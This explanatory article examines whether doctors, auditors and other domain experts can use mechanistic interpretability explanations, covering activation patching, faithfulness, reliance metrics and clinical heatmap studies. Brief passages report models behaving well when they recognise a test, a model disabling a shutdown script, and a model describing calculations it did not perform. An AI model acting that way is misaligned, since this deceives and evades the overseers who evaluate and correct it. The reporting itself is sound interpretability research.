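# Can domain experts use mechanistic explanations of how AI models reason?

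## What a mechanistic explanation is and what it means to use one

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model gives the outputs it does. Most modern models are neural networks, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside them. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability studies that procedure by examining the network's internal computations.

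Most people who produce mechanistic explanations are machine-learning researchers, but the people who have to act on a model's output usually are not. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside an AI-generated assessment, a biologist works with a model that predicts which mutations cause disease, and an auditor has to decide whether a bank may use a credit model. A domain expert, such as the radiologist or the biologist, is trained in the field where the model is used but not in machine learning. "Non-specialist" is a wider term that covers anyone without machine-learning training, including ordinary users, managers and regulators. Whether these people can use a mechanistic explanation depends on what it contains and on what counts as using it.

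### Layers, activations and kinds of explanation

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The list that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input is called an activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a separate activation for each token at each layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta that anyone may download, has 126 layers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 1,260 activations, each a list of thousands of numbers with no labels to show what they represent.

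Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input contributed to that output. A saliency map displays these scores as a heatmap over the X-ray, and might highlight the lower left lung. It shows a radiologist where the influential pixels are, but not what the network did with them.

A concept-based explanation describes what influenced a model's output in terms people use. For example, it might show that "fluid in the lung" pushed the model towards pneumonia and that "enlarged heart" had no effect. Someone usually has to choose the concepts in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the link between concept and output is often only a correlation.

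A mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. In the X-ray example, a researcher might find a feature for fluid, where a feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, and then suppress it to check whether the pneumonia score falls. The boundary with concept-based work is blurred, because a concept-based explanation becomes mechanistic once somebody intervenes on the concept inside the network and measures the effect.

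### A worked example: the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues use this pair of prompts to teach two standard techniques on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

One technique, the logit lens, translates an activation into words. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the final activation *h* by a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix *W*. The product *Wh* contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the top-scoring token is normally the next word. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the same table to activations from earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This can work because each layer adds its result to a running total, so an early activation is a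 partial version of the final one. In the Eiffel Tower run, the lens at layer 20 over the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

So information about France and Paris is present at that point, but the model may not use it. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks high early on, and early layers may hold information in a format that the final table decodes incorrectly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish what a network represents from what it uses, and they draw a parallel with neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

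The other technique, activation patching, tests for use. It takes three runs:

1. The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, gets "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. She runs the Colosseum prompt and gets "Rome".
3. She runs the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20 she overwrites the activation at "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", with the saved activation from "Tower". All the later layers then compute as usual.

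The model now answers "Paris". Researchers often want a number as well as a changed word. Let *M* be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The share of the difference that the patch carries over is

(*M* in the patched run − *M* in the Colosseum run) ÷ (*M* in the Eiffel Tower run − *M* in the Colosseum run).

A value near 0 means the patch had almost no effect, and a value near 1 means it moved the model all the way to the other answer. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can be above 1 or below 0, which makes it hard to interpret.

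This is good evidence that the copied activation was enough to turn "Rome" into "Paris" in this one sentence. Lincroft and colleagues note that a single patch does not show that the information is only in that location, or that the same location matters for another pair of prompts. Researchers repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompts before they claim more. The patch also copies the whole list of numbers at once, so it does not show which part of the list changed the answer. The lens showed the words "France" and "Paris", so it is reasonable to guess that information about them caused the change.

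The patch also doesn't explain how the early layers got from "Tower" to France, or how the later layers turn the copied activation into a city. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. Knowing that changing a part changes the output still leaves several possible explanations of what the part does. An intervention can also make an important part look unimportant. When researchers switch off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss.

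More ambitious work tries to connect several steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas active between the Dallas features and the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This traced the effect to something much narrower than a whole activation. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so the two steps only partly explain the answer. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

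### Faithful, plausible, usable

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should judge the two separately. For domain experts, usability matters at least as much. An explanation is usable if somebody does a job better with it than without it.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful account, with its two parallel paths, would strike most people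 as a strange way to add.

The schoolbook account is still useful, because a reader can follow it on paper and confirm that the answer is 95. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that the reasoning text a language model writes can be a valid way to reach the solution without being the way the model reached it. But the schoolbook account would be a poor guide to which sums the model will get wrong. Whether an explanation is usable depends on the task and on the person using it. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a domain expert, and vice versa.

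Each property can also turn up alone.

An explanation can be plausible without describing what the model did. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily calculate, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one inside the model. A reader could not tell from this explanation that the answer was a guess.

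An explanation can be faithful to the model without being understandable to people. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the pair could develop a private code, with text that maps exactly onto the activation but that no human can read. Real circuit diagrams have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, which is more time than a clinician with patients waiting has.

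An explanation can be usable even if it doesn't describe what the network is doing. Suppose an auditor studies the past alarms of a hospital's sepsis model and notices that it nearly always raises one when staff ordered a certain blood test at night. This rule makes no medical sense, and the network may well be responding to something else that goes along with night-time tests. The rule still predicts the alarms, and a nurse who knows it can discount some of the false ones.

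The sepsis rule will fail, though, when the hospital changes its testing schedule, and this is the main practical argument for wanting faithfulness as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this argument into a test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. Passing the test seems to be good evidence of faithfulness, but using it as a definition has two problems. The private code fails the test because no one can read it, and the night-time rule passes as long as the schedule stays the same.

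### What counts as use

Four things a person might do with an explanation can be measured.

One way to use an explanation is to predict the model's output, which researchers call simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a forward version, in which a person sees a case and its explanation and estimates what the model will output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a counterfactual version, in which the person sees the original case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered case. *Rules or Weights?* also reverses this task by asking the user to find a change that would flip the output. The score that matters is the difference between people who had the explanation and people who did not. The counterfactual test is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation of the original case often reveals the original output.

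**Catching the model's errors.** The measure is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, or of faults that they find and fix, with and without the explanation.

Using an explanation can also mean **deciding better on the task**. A radiologist's job is to diagnose the patient, and predicting the model is at most a means to that. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies compare the joint accuracy of person and AI to that of the person alone. To judge an explanation, the comparison should be with people who saw only the AI's answer, because the answer alone may account for all of the improvement. Changing the baseline can change the conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it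 further.

An expert can use a mechanistic explanation to learn something about the domain, because a model may have found a pattern in cells or scans that no human has described. An expert who has learned the pattern should do better on new cases without the model. If the pattern is new to science, she should also be able to confirm it with data that did not come from the model. Hu and colleagues insist on such independent evidence because a network can solve a task in a way that is unrelated to the real-world process that produced its training data.

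Ratings of trust and satisfaction measure none of these. Many studies use them, perhaps because they are easy to collect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that they fall short because trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does case by case. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she has no choice. The review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices, who had no expertise relevant to the task.

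### Overreliance, underreliance and a worked case

Overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. If an expert answers 100 yes/no cases with an AI that is right on 80 of them, she is correct whenever she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, because each case has only two possible answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
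|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 78 |
| Rejects the AI when it is right (underreliance) | 4 | 2 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases; overreliance) | 12 | 16 |
| Rejects the AI when it is wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Agrees with the AI | 88 | 94 |
| Answers correctly | 84 | 82 |

The explanations made her agree with the AI more often, and her accuracy fell. Her underreliance dropped from 5% of the cases where the AI was right to 2.5%, which gained her two correct answers. But her overreliance rose from 60% of the cases where the AI was wrong to 80%, which lost her four. Researchers who measured only agreement would have reported a success, and a trust questionnaire would have supported that conclusion if she also found the explanations reassuring.

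Accuracy alone can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes/no cases, and a person follows it on a random 70% of them. She scores 60%. If something persuades her to follow it on a random 90%, she scores 70%, though she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when 240 online participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Explanations made the participants' decisions more accurate, but when the researchers separated the outcomes, the gain came from participants following the AI more, whether or not it was right.

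Agreement is also hard to interpret because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. That protocol takes longer, and doctors' time is expensive. Cases where the AI is wrong are also scarce by design. A radiologist who reads 20 scans with an AI that is right 80% of the time sees about four errors, and her overreliance score is based only on those cases.

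## Three views on whether experts can use explanations of a model

The makers of a medical AI model could explain each output to doctors in medical terms. They could instead show doctors how often the model is right on patients like theirs, without explaining its outputs. Or they could ask specialists to study the model's internals and pass on only the results, such as a corrected model or a warning about where it fails. Each approach has serious defenders. Much of their debate is about heatmaps and other explanations that are older than most mechanistic work, and only some of it applies to explanations of a model's internals.

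### Putting explanations in the expert's terms

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, think that domain experts can use explanations but that interpretability researchers have rarely produced suitable ones. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions with a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that somebody would not have made without the insight. By this standard, a radiologist who finds an explanation convincing but makes the diagnosis she was going to make anyway has not acted on it.

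Actionability varies along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies what to do, and validation is how much evidence there is that doing it helps. Suppose researchers find that a hospital's sepsis model gives too much weight to age. The recommendation "Hospitals should take care with older patients" scores low on both. "Nurses should repeat the blood pressure reading before acting on an alarm for anyone over 80" is concrete, but it isn't validated until a hospital tries it and counts the false alarms and missed cases. Orgad and colleagues don't ask every paper to score high. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table. The idea had little practical use at the time, but others later built on it to edit the facts a model has stored.

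The same finding can also be useful to one group and useless to another. They distinguish five audiences:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
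| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations tied to what matters in their field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A high-level reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

A doctor belongs in two of these rows. She is a domain expert when she checks whether the model's reasoning makes medical sense, and an end user when she has ten minutes to decide whether to accept or override its output for one patient.

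On this view, the main obstacle for experts is translating internal signals into meaningful concepts, a step Orgad and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck". A radiologist needs to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on something clinically relevant, and she can't learn that from a set of influential pixels. Circuit research is often no better, since even a developer gets little from learning that layers 7 and 9 interact. Orgad and colleagues hope for automated methods that turn such results into the concepts of a field. Other obstacles would remain, because current methods require users to know a model's internals and some specialised software well. Most methods also need the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private.

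This argument does more to explain why experts have had so little to use than to show that they would benefit. In most of the validated successes that Orgad and colleagues list, developers changed a model. Their leading clinical example combines GPT-4 with a rule-based program to extract clinical data, and the rules seem to help radiologists audit the system more than any account of GPT-4's internals does. Orgad and colleagues accept that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, and they want researchers to test explanations on people doing real tasks.

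*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an approximate explanation is not necessarily worse for doctors than no explanation. Critics conclude that it is, because translation usually loses something. A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model that people cannot understand directly, usually by approximating how its outputs depend on its inputs. Saliency maps are the best-known kind in radiology.

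Their defence starts with the explanations doctors give each other. Doctors rely every day on senior colleagues' explanations of diagnoses, though the reasons given often do not match the mental process behind the diagnosis. Science also gains understanding from idealisations that are literally false, such as treating a planet as a single point. On this account, a doctor needs an explanation to give her functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different. If she knows that a risk score depends heavily on the white cell count, she can discount the score when she suspects the laboratory mixed up the samples.

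Hatherley and colleagues also describe a problem of reconciliation. When a model flags a scan without an explanation and the scan looks normal to the doctor, she has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. If an explanation points to a faint shadow behind the heart, she can look again. They cite a trial in which heatmaps helped radiologists find lung lesions. They respond to the charge that explanations make people overconfident by arguing that human explanations do too. Designers can reduce the risk, for example by making the doctor commit to her own answer before she sees the model's.

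The comparison with human colleagues is weaker than it looks. A doctor can question a colleague and learn over the years what that colleague tends to get wrong. Hatherley and colleagues themselves give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal by citing the budget, when his real worry is what the change would do to his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still refuse if the money became available. Like the night-time rule for sepsis alarms, a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model works only until circumstances change.

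### Testing the model instead of explaining it

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude that current explanation techniques fail in ways that cause problems when doctors use them to make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere). They also caution against making explainability a condition for using a model in the clinic.

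They argue partly that explaining a model's answer does not justify it. Suppose a doctor knew for certain that a model diagnosed pneumonia because it detected fluid in the lungs. The doctor still wouldn't know whether to believe the diagnosis, because the fluid might come from heart failure instead. A record of how often the model is right on similar patients is direct evidence of whether to believe it.

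Medicine already largely works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

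The analogy with drugs is limited because a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys new scanners or admits different patients, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Validation therefore has to be repeated, and even then it measures accuracy only in the situations somebody thought to test.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi co-authored, extends the case well beyond medicine. Its central argument, the "deep-superficial paradox", is that a detailed account of a complex model can be faithful but will overwhelm the user, while a simple one is easy to follow but leaves out or misstates what the model did. Mechanistic explanations are open to this objection too, because the circuit diagrams that take hours to read are deep and a one-line summary of one is superficial.

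Afroogh and colleagues also reject several assumptions they find in the field, including that models reason roughly as people do and that explanations teach users when to trust a model. They think users fill the gaps in an explanation with their own reasoning. A pathologist who sees a heatmap over a group of abnormal cells is likely to assume the model noticed what she would have noticed. Approximate explanations also tend to be least accurate on borderline cases, where she would most want one.

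Their most interesting objection is that users easily mistake an explanation of a model for a description of the world. This objection would apply even if the explanation were perfectly faithful. They use the example of a loan model that relies on age although age does not predict default. To see how this can happen, suppose a customer's savings are *S* = *D* + *A*, where *D* is related to default and *A* depends only on age and is unrelated to default. A model that computes *S* − *A* recovers *D* exactly. Age then matters as much to the calculation as savings do, though age alone does not predict default. An explanation that reported the model's heavy use of age would be correct, but a loan officer would probably conclude from it that older or younger customers are a bad risk. An intervention inside the network would not prevent this mistake, because it would confirm that the model does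 use age.

They add a logical argument against explaining one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matches the first completely and faithfully, the first can be understood directly and the second is unnecessary. If it does not match, someone has to explain how the two are related, which takes a third model, and so on without end. This argument seems too strong, because it would also rule out street maps, which leave out nearly everything about a city but help people find their way without a second map. It also has less force against mechanistic work, where researchers can test a partial claim by changing the original network. It does apply to mechanistic methods that study a simplified copy of the network, since the copy may behave differently from the original.

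In place of explanations, Afroogh and colleagues propose that domain experts systematically test and certify a model's outputs. Other users would then rely on the certified outputs, much as patients take prescribed medicines without understanding the pharmacology. Experts would still have a large role, comparing outputs with established knowledge and with real patients' outcomes.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, defended a variant in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models simple enough to be their own explanation, such as a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up. Hatherley and colleagues quote her argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so one would need only the explanation. She also gave an example of how little a heatmap can tell a user.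 A method produced one heatmap to explain why a picture of a dog might be a husky and another to explain why it might be a flute, and the two highlighted almost the same parts of the picture.

Simple models can let domain experts see and correct mistakes. In a well-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. A doctor can see that this happened because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. Using the score to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weight on asthma they could see and change.

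The simpler model may be less accurate, and patients are harmed if it misses more disease. That loss may be worth accepting if doctors use the simpler model so much better that patients do better overall. The loss may also be small when the data is a table of lab values. Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to large language models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, reports some progress on models that are interpretable by design but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

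### Leaving the internals to specialists

A person can accept most of these criticisms and still want researchers to look inside models. Afroogh and colleagues themselves would keep such work as a tool for developers, as long as nobody offers it to users as a reason to accept an output. Experts would then benefit indirectly.

The Google DeepMind post argues in detail for one kind of specialist work. The post is about preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and does not discuss doctors or auditors. But if it is right about what interpretability is good for, most of the benefit to experts would come through specialists. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks almost completely. They were disappointed by the progress, including their own, and now start from a problem they want to solve. They choose a proxy task, a measurable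 task on today's models that stands in for the problem, and try the simplest methods first.

Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. To weaken the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector, a direction that they can add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

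A company deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know that the 0% was misleading, and it could use that information without knowing what a steering vector is. The researchers did not need a full explanation either. Google DeepMind stresses that their understanding of what was happening inside the model was highly incomplete. This leaves room for error, because the vector might have contained something related to bad behaviour and so caused part of the effect it was meant to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but a non-specialist who saw only the 8% figure would not know to ask about it.

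The team also describes how specialists can mislead themselves. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They judged these networks mainly by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how few features they used, but it was unclear what a better score meant in practice. When researchers tried the features on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. But since specialists needed practical tests to find the weaknesses, it would be unwise to give doctors the same features just because they rebuild activations accurately.

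The team's preference for simple methods partly weakens the argument for leaving the work to specialists. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. From the model's written reasoning, and without needing to examine its internal computations, they guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. A careful domain expert could learn to run an investigation like that in her own field.

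Experts might also benefit from research with no application in view. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues this from the history of glass. By 1600, glassmakers on Murano, near Venice, were selling spectacles, and Bau compares their work to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609 Galileo made a telescope with Murano lenses and showed Venetian senators ships that were fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because people have a second example of intelligence for the first time and can take it apart. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing a serious question, whether the Earth moves, and Bau agreed and revised the post.

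Bau fits this camp only in part, because some of the work he favors explains models to domain experts. He divides his lab's research into detecting deception by AI, expanding human insight and doing basic science, and considers expanding human insight the most important. He wants people to learn things from AI that no human has known, and recommends a study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from a chess program.

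In practice, these researchers disagree about how long to follow an idea before asking whether it is useful. Google DeepMind suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would test the insight. A reader replied that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict what their theories would be good for. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau, since they want the field to track practical results without requiring them of every project. The difference hardly matters to a hospital choosing a model this year, because curiosity-driven work has no deadline for producing something the hospital can use.

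### What would settle the disagreement

The views conflict most directly over whether explanations improve experts' decisions, which few researchers have tested. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that prospective studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment are scarce. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI models for kidney disease, found that none of the reviewed studies that offered explanations had thoroughly validated them with clinicians.

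A fair test would compare experts who saw only the model's answer, experts who also saw its record on similar cases, and experts who also saw an explanation. If faithful explanations in the experts' own terms repeatedly helped no more than the performance record, that would count heavily against Orgad and colleagues and against Hatherley and colleagues. If experts with explanations rejected more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, that would count against Ghassemi and Afroogh. So would a model that passed external validation and then harmed patients through a fault that an explanation had revealed. A single trial of one kind of heatmap would be weak evidence either way.

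Translation also depends on models and experts sharing concepts. If a network recognises pneumonia using a concept close to "fluid in the lung", a researcher can find that feature and name it. If it uses hundreds of slight regularities in texture that no radiologist has a word for, any short explanation in medical terms will be partly invented. Google DeepMind's impression is that networks contain both, with some legible structure behind the main factors in their behaviour and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, useful explanations of typical cases could be possible. But a model's strangest errors may well come from the messy rules, and those are the errors an expert most needs help with. Translation would look less promising if explanations in an expert's concepts predicted a model's ordinary outputs well but its mistakes badly.

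It is also unclear whether explanations of a model's internals help experts more than heatmaps do. Afroogh and colleagues report that certain heatmap methods produce similar pictures even after researchers randomise the network's learned numbers, so those pictures cannot depend much on what the network learned. An explanation based on changing a part of the network and measuring the effect should be much less prone to this problem. But Google DeepMind's researchers no longer think that methods using internals are inherently more rigorous. And a more faithful explanation doesn't help with the loan officer's mistake about age, or with a user who treats any explanation as a sign of competence. If experts overrelied on a model as much with tested mechanistic explanations as with heatmaps, the critics could fairly extend their case to the newer methods.

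Finally, it matters whether domain experts can delegate the job of checking a model. Patients delegate to doctors and pharmacists, but regulators, published trials and liability law support that arrangement. Interpretability has few such safeguards so far. Orgad and colleagues describe credibly showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public. Interpretability specialists may also lack the domain knowledge to recognise a fault. One who found that a model treats asthma as protective in pneumonia patients might record it as a medical fact, while a chest physician would be alarmed. If domain experts who examined a model's internals themselves regularly found serious faults that specialists had missed, that would be strong evidence against delegation. The case for delegation would also weaken if audits of internals rarely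 found anything that ordinary testing had missed, because experts would then gain little even from audits that specialists did for them.

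## Do heatmaps and attribution scores improve experts' decisions?

Researchers have tested heatmaps on doctors far more than any other explanation of an AI model. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, and 37 used attributions. Some experiments found that doctors made better decisions with a heatmap, while others found no effect or a harmful one. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in what the researchers compared, who took part and how often the AI was wrong.

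### How a heatmap is made

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. Let *y* be the model's score for pneumonia and *x* the brightness of one pixel. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*x* is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. If making the pixel 0.01 brighter raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. One backward pass through the network calculates the gradient for every pixel. The map then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, usually ignoring its sign.

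A gradient measures how much a model's score changes when an input changes slightly, which is not always the same as how much that input contributed to the score. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two pixels' brightness, capped at 1. If both have brightness 1, the score is 1, and darkening either one slightly doesn't change it. Both gradients are 0, although the score came entirely from those two pixels.

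Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is the most common method in the review, with 20 of the 51 studies using it. It works on a late layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. The activation at that layer is a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel has one number for each region of the image, which records how strongly that region matches some pattern the network has learned. Let *A*<sub>*k*,*ij*</sub> be the number in channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and let *Z* be the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the score over that channel's cells:

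*α*<sub>*k*</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A*<sub>*k*,*ij*</sub>

It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and replaces negative totals with zero:

*H*<sub>*ij*</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α*<sub>*k*</sub> *A*<sub>*k*,*ij*</sub>)

Suppose a network has two channels, each with a 2×2 grid. The gradients in channel 1 are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5, and those in channel 2 are −1.4, −0.6, −1.2 and −0.8, which average −1. Channel 1 then counts towards pneumonia and channel 2 counts against it.

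| Region | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | (0.5 × channel 1) − channel 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid over the X-ray, and the radiologist sees a bright patch in the upper left and a fainter one below it. The two regions on the right look identical to her, even though the upper right contains strong evidence against pneumonia and the lower right contains nothing that either channel responded to.

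The map also doesn't show what channel 1 responds to. It would look the same for cloudy tissue, the edge of a rib, or a tube that staff inserted because the patient was already ill. Attribution scores for a table of lab values lose less information. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, gives each value a positive or negative score, so a doctor can see that a high white cell count raised the predicted risk, but not how the model combined it with the other values.

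### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Some of the best evidence for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran nearly the same experiment on two groups of experts. They randomly assigned each participant to see either the AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, or the same score with a heatmap. This separates the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's answer.

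One group, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The other group, 113 radiologists in the United States, looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Since most images were normal, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on abnormal ones.

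| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers accept more of the AI's right advice and reject more of its wrong advice, without slowing them down. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

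The radiologists also improved, by 4.7 percentage points, but only by raising fewer false alarms. They caught the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps made them about 10 points more likely to follow the AI when it was right, but also 7 points more likely to follow it when it was wrong (from about 42% to 49%). Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for this rise in overreliance, and it may be chance, because the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The heatmaps seem mostly to have made radiologists defer to the AI more in general, which helps when the AI is right nine times out of ten.

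The task probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. The factory heatmaps highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, so they came close to pointing out the defect itself. A worker who looks there can usually see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Using the factory heatmaps doesn't seem to have required much expertise, since people recruited online gained 6.3 points on the same boards, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

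### What the heatmap adds to the AI's answer

Many other studies attribute some or all of the benefit of the AI's answer to the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map. SmoothGrad made the map by averaging the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the map added. The last increase was not statistically significant.

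Across the 875 readings the neurosurgeons made in each condition, the prediction added about 45 correct readings and the saliency map added about seven more. Practice could account for some of those seven, because the map came last. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. The review counts this study among the 23 out of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions, but it cites the whole rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, most of which came from the prediction. Its tally therefore overstates what explanations contribute, though it is hard to know by how much without checking the other 22 studies in the same way.

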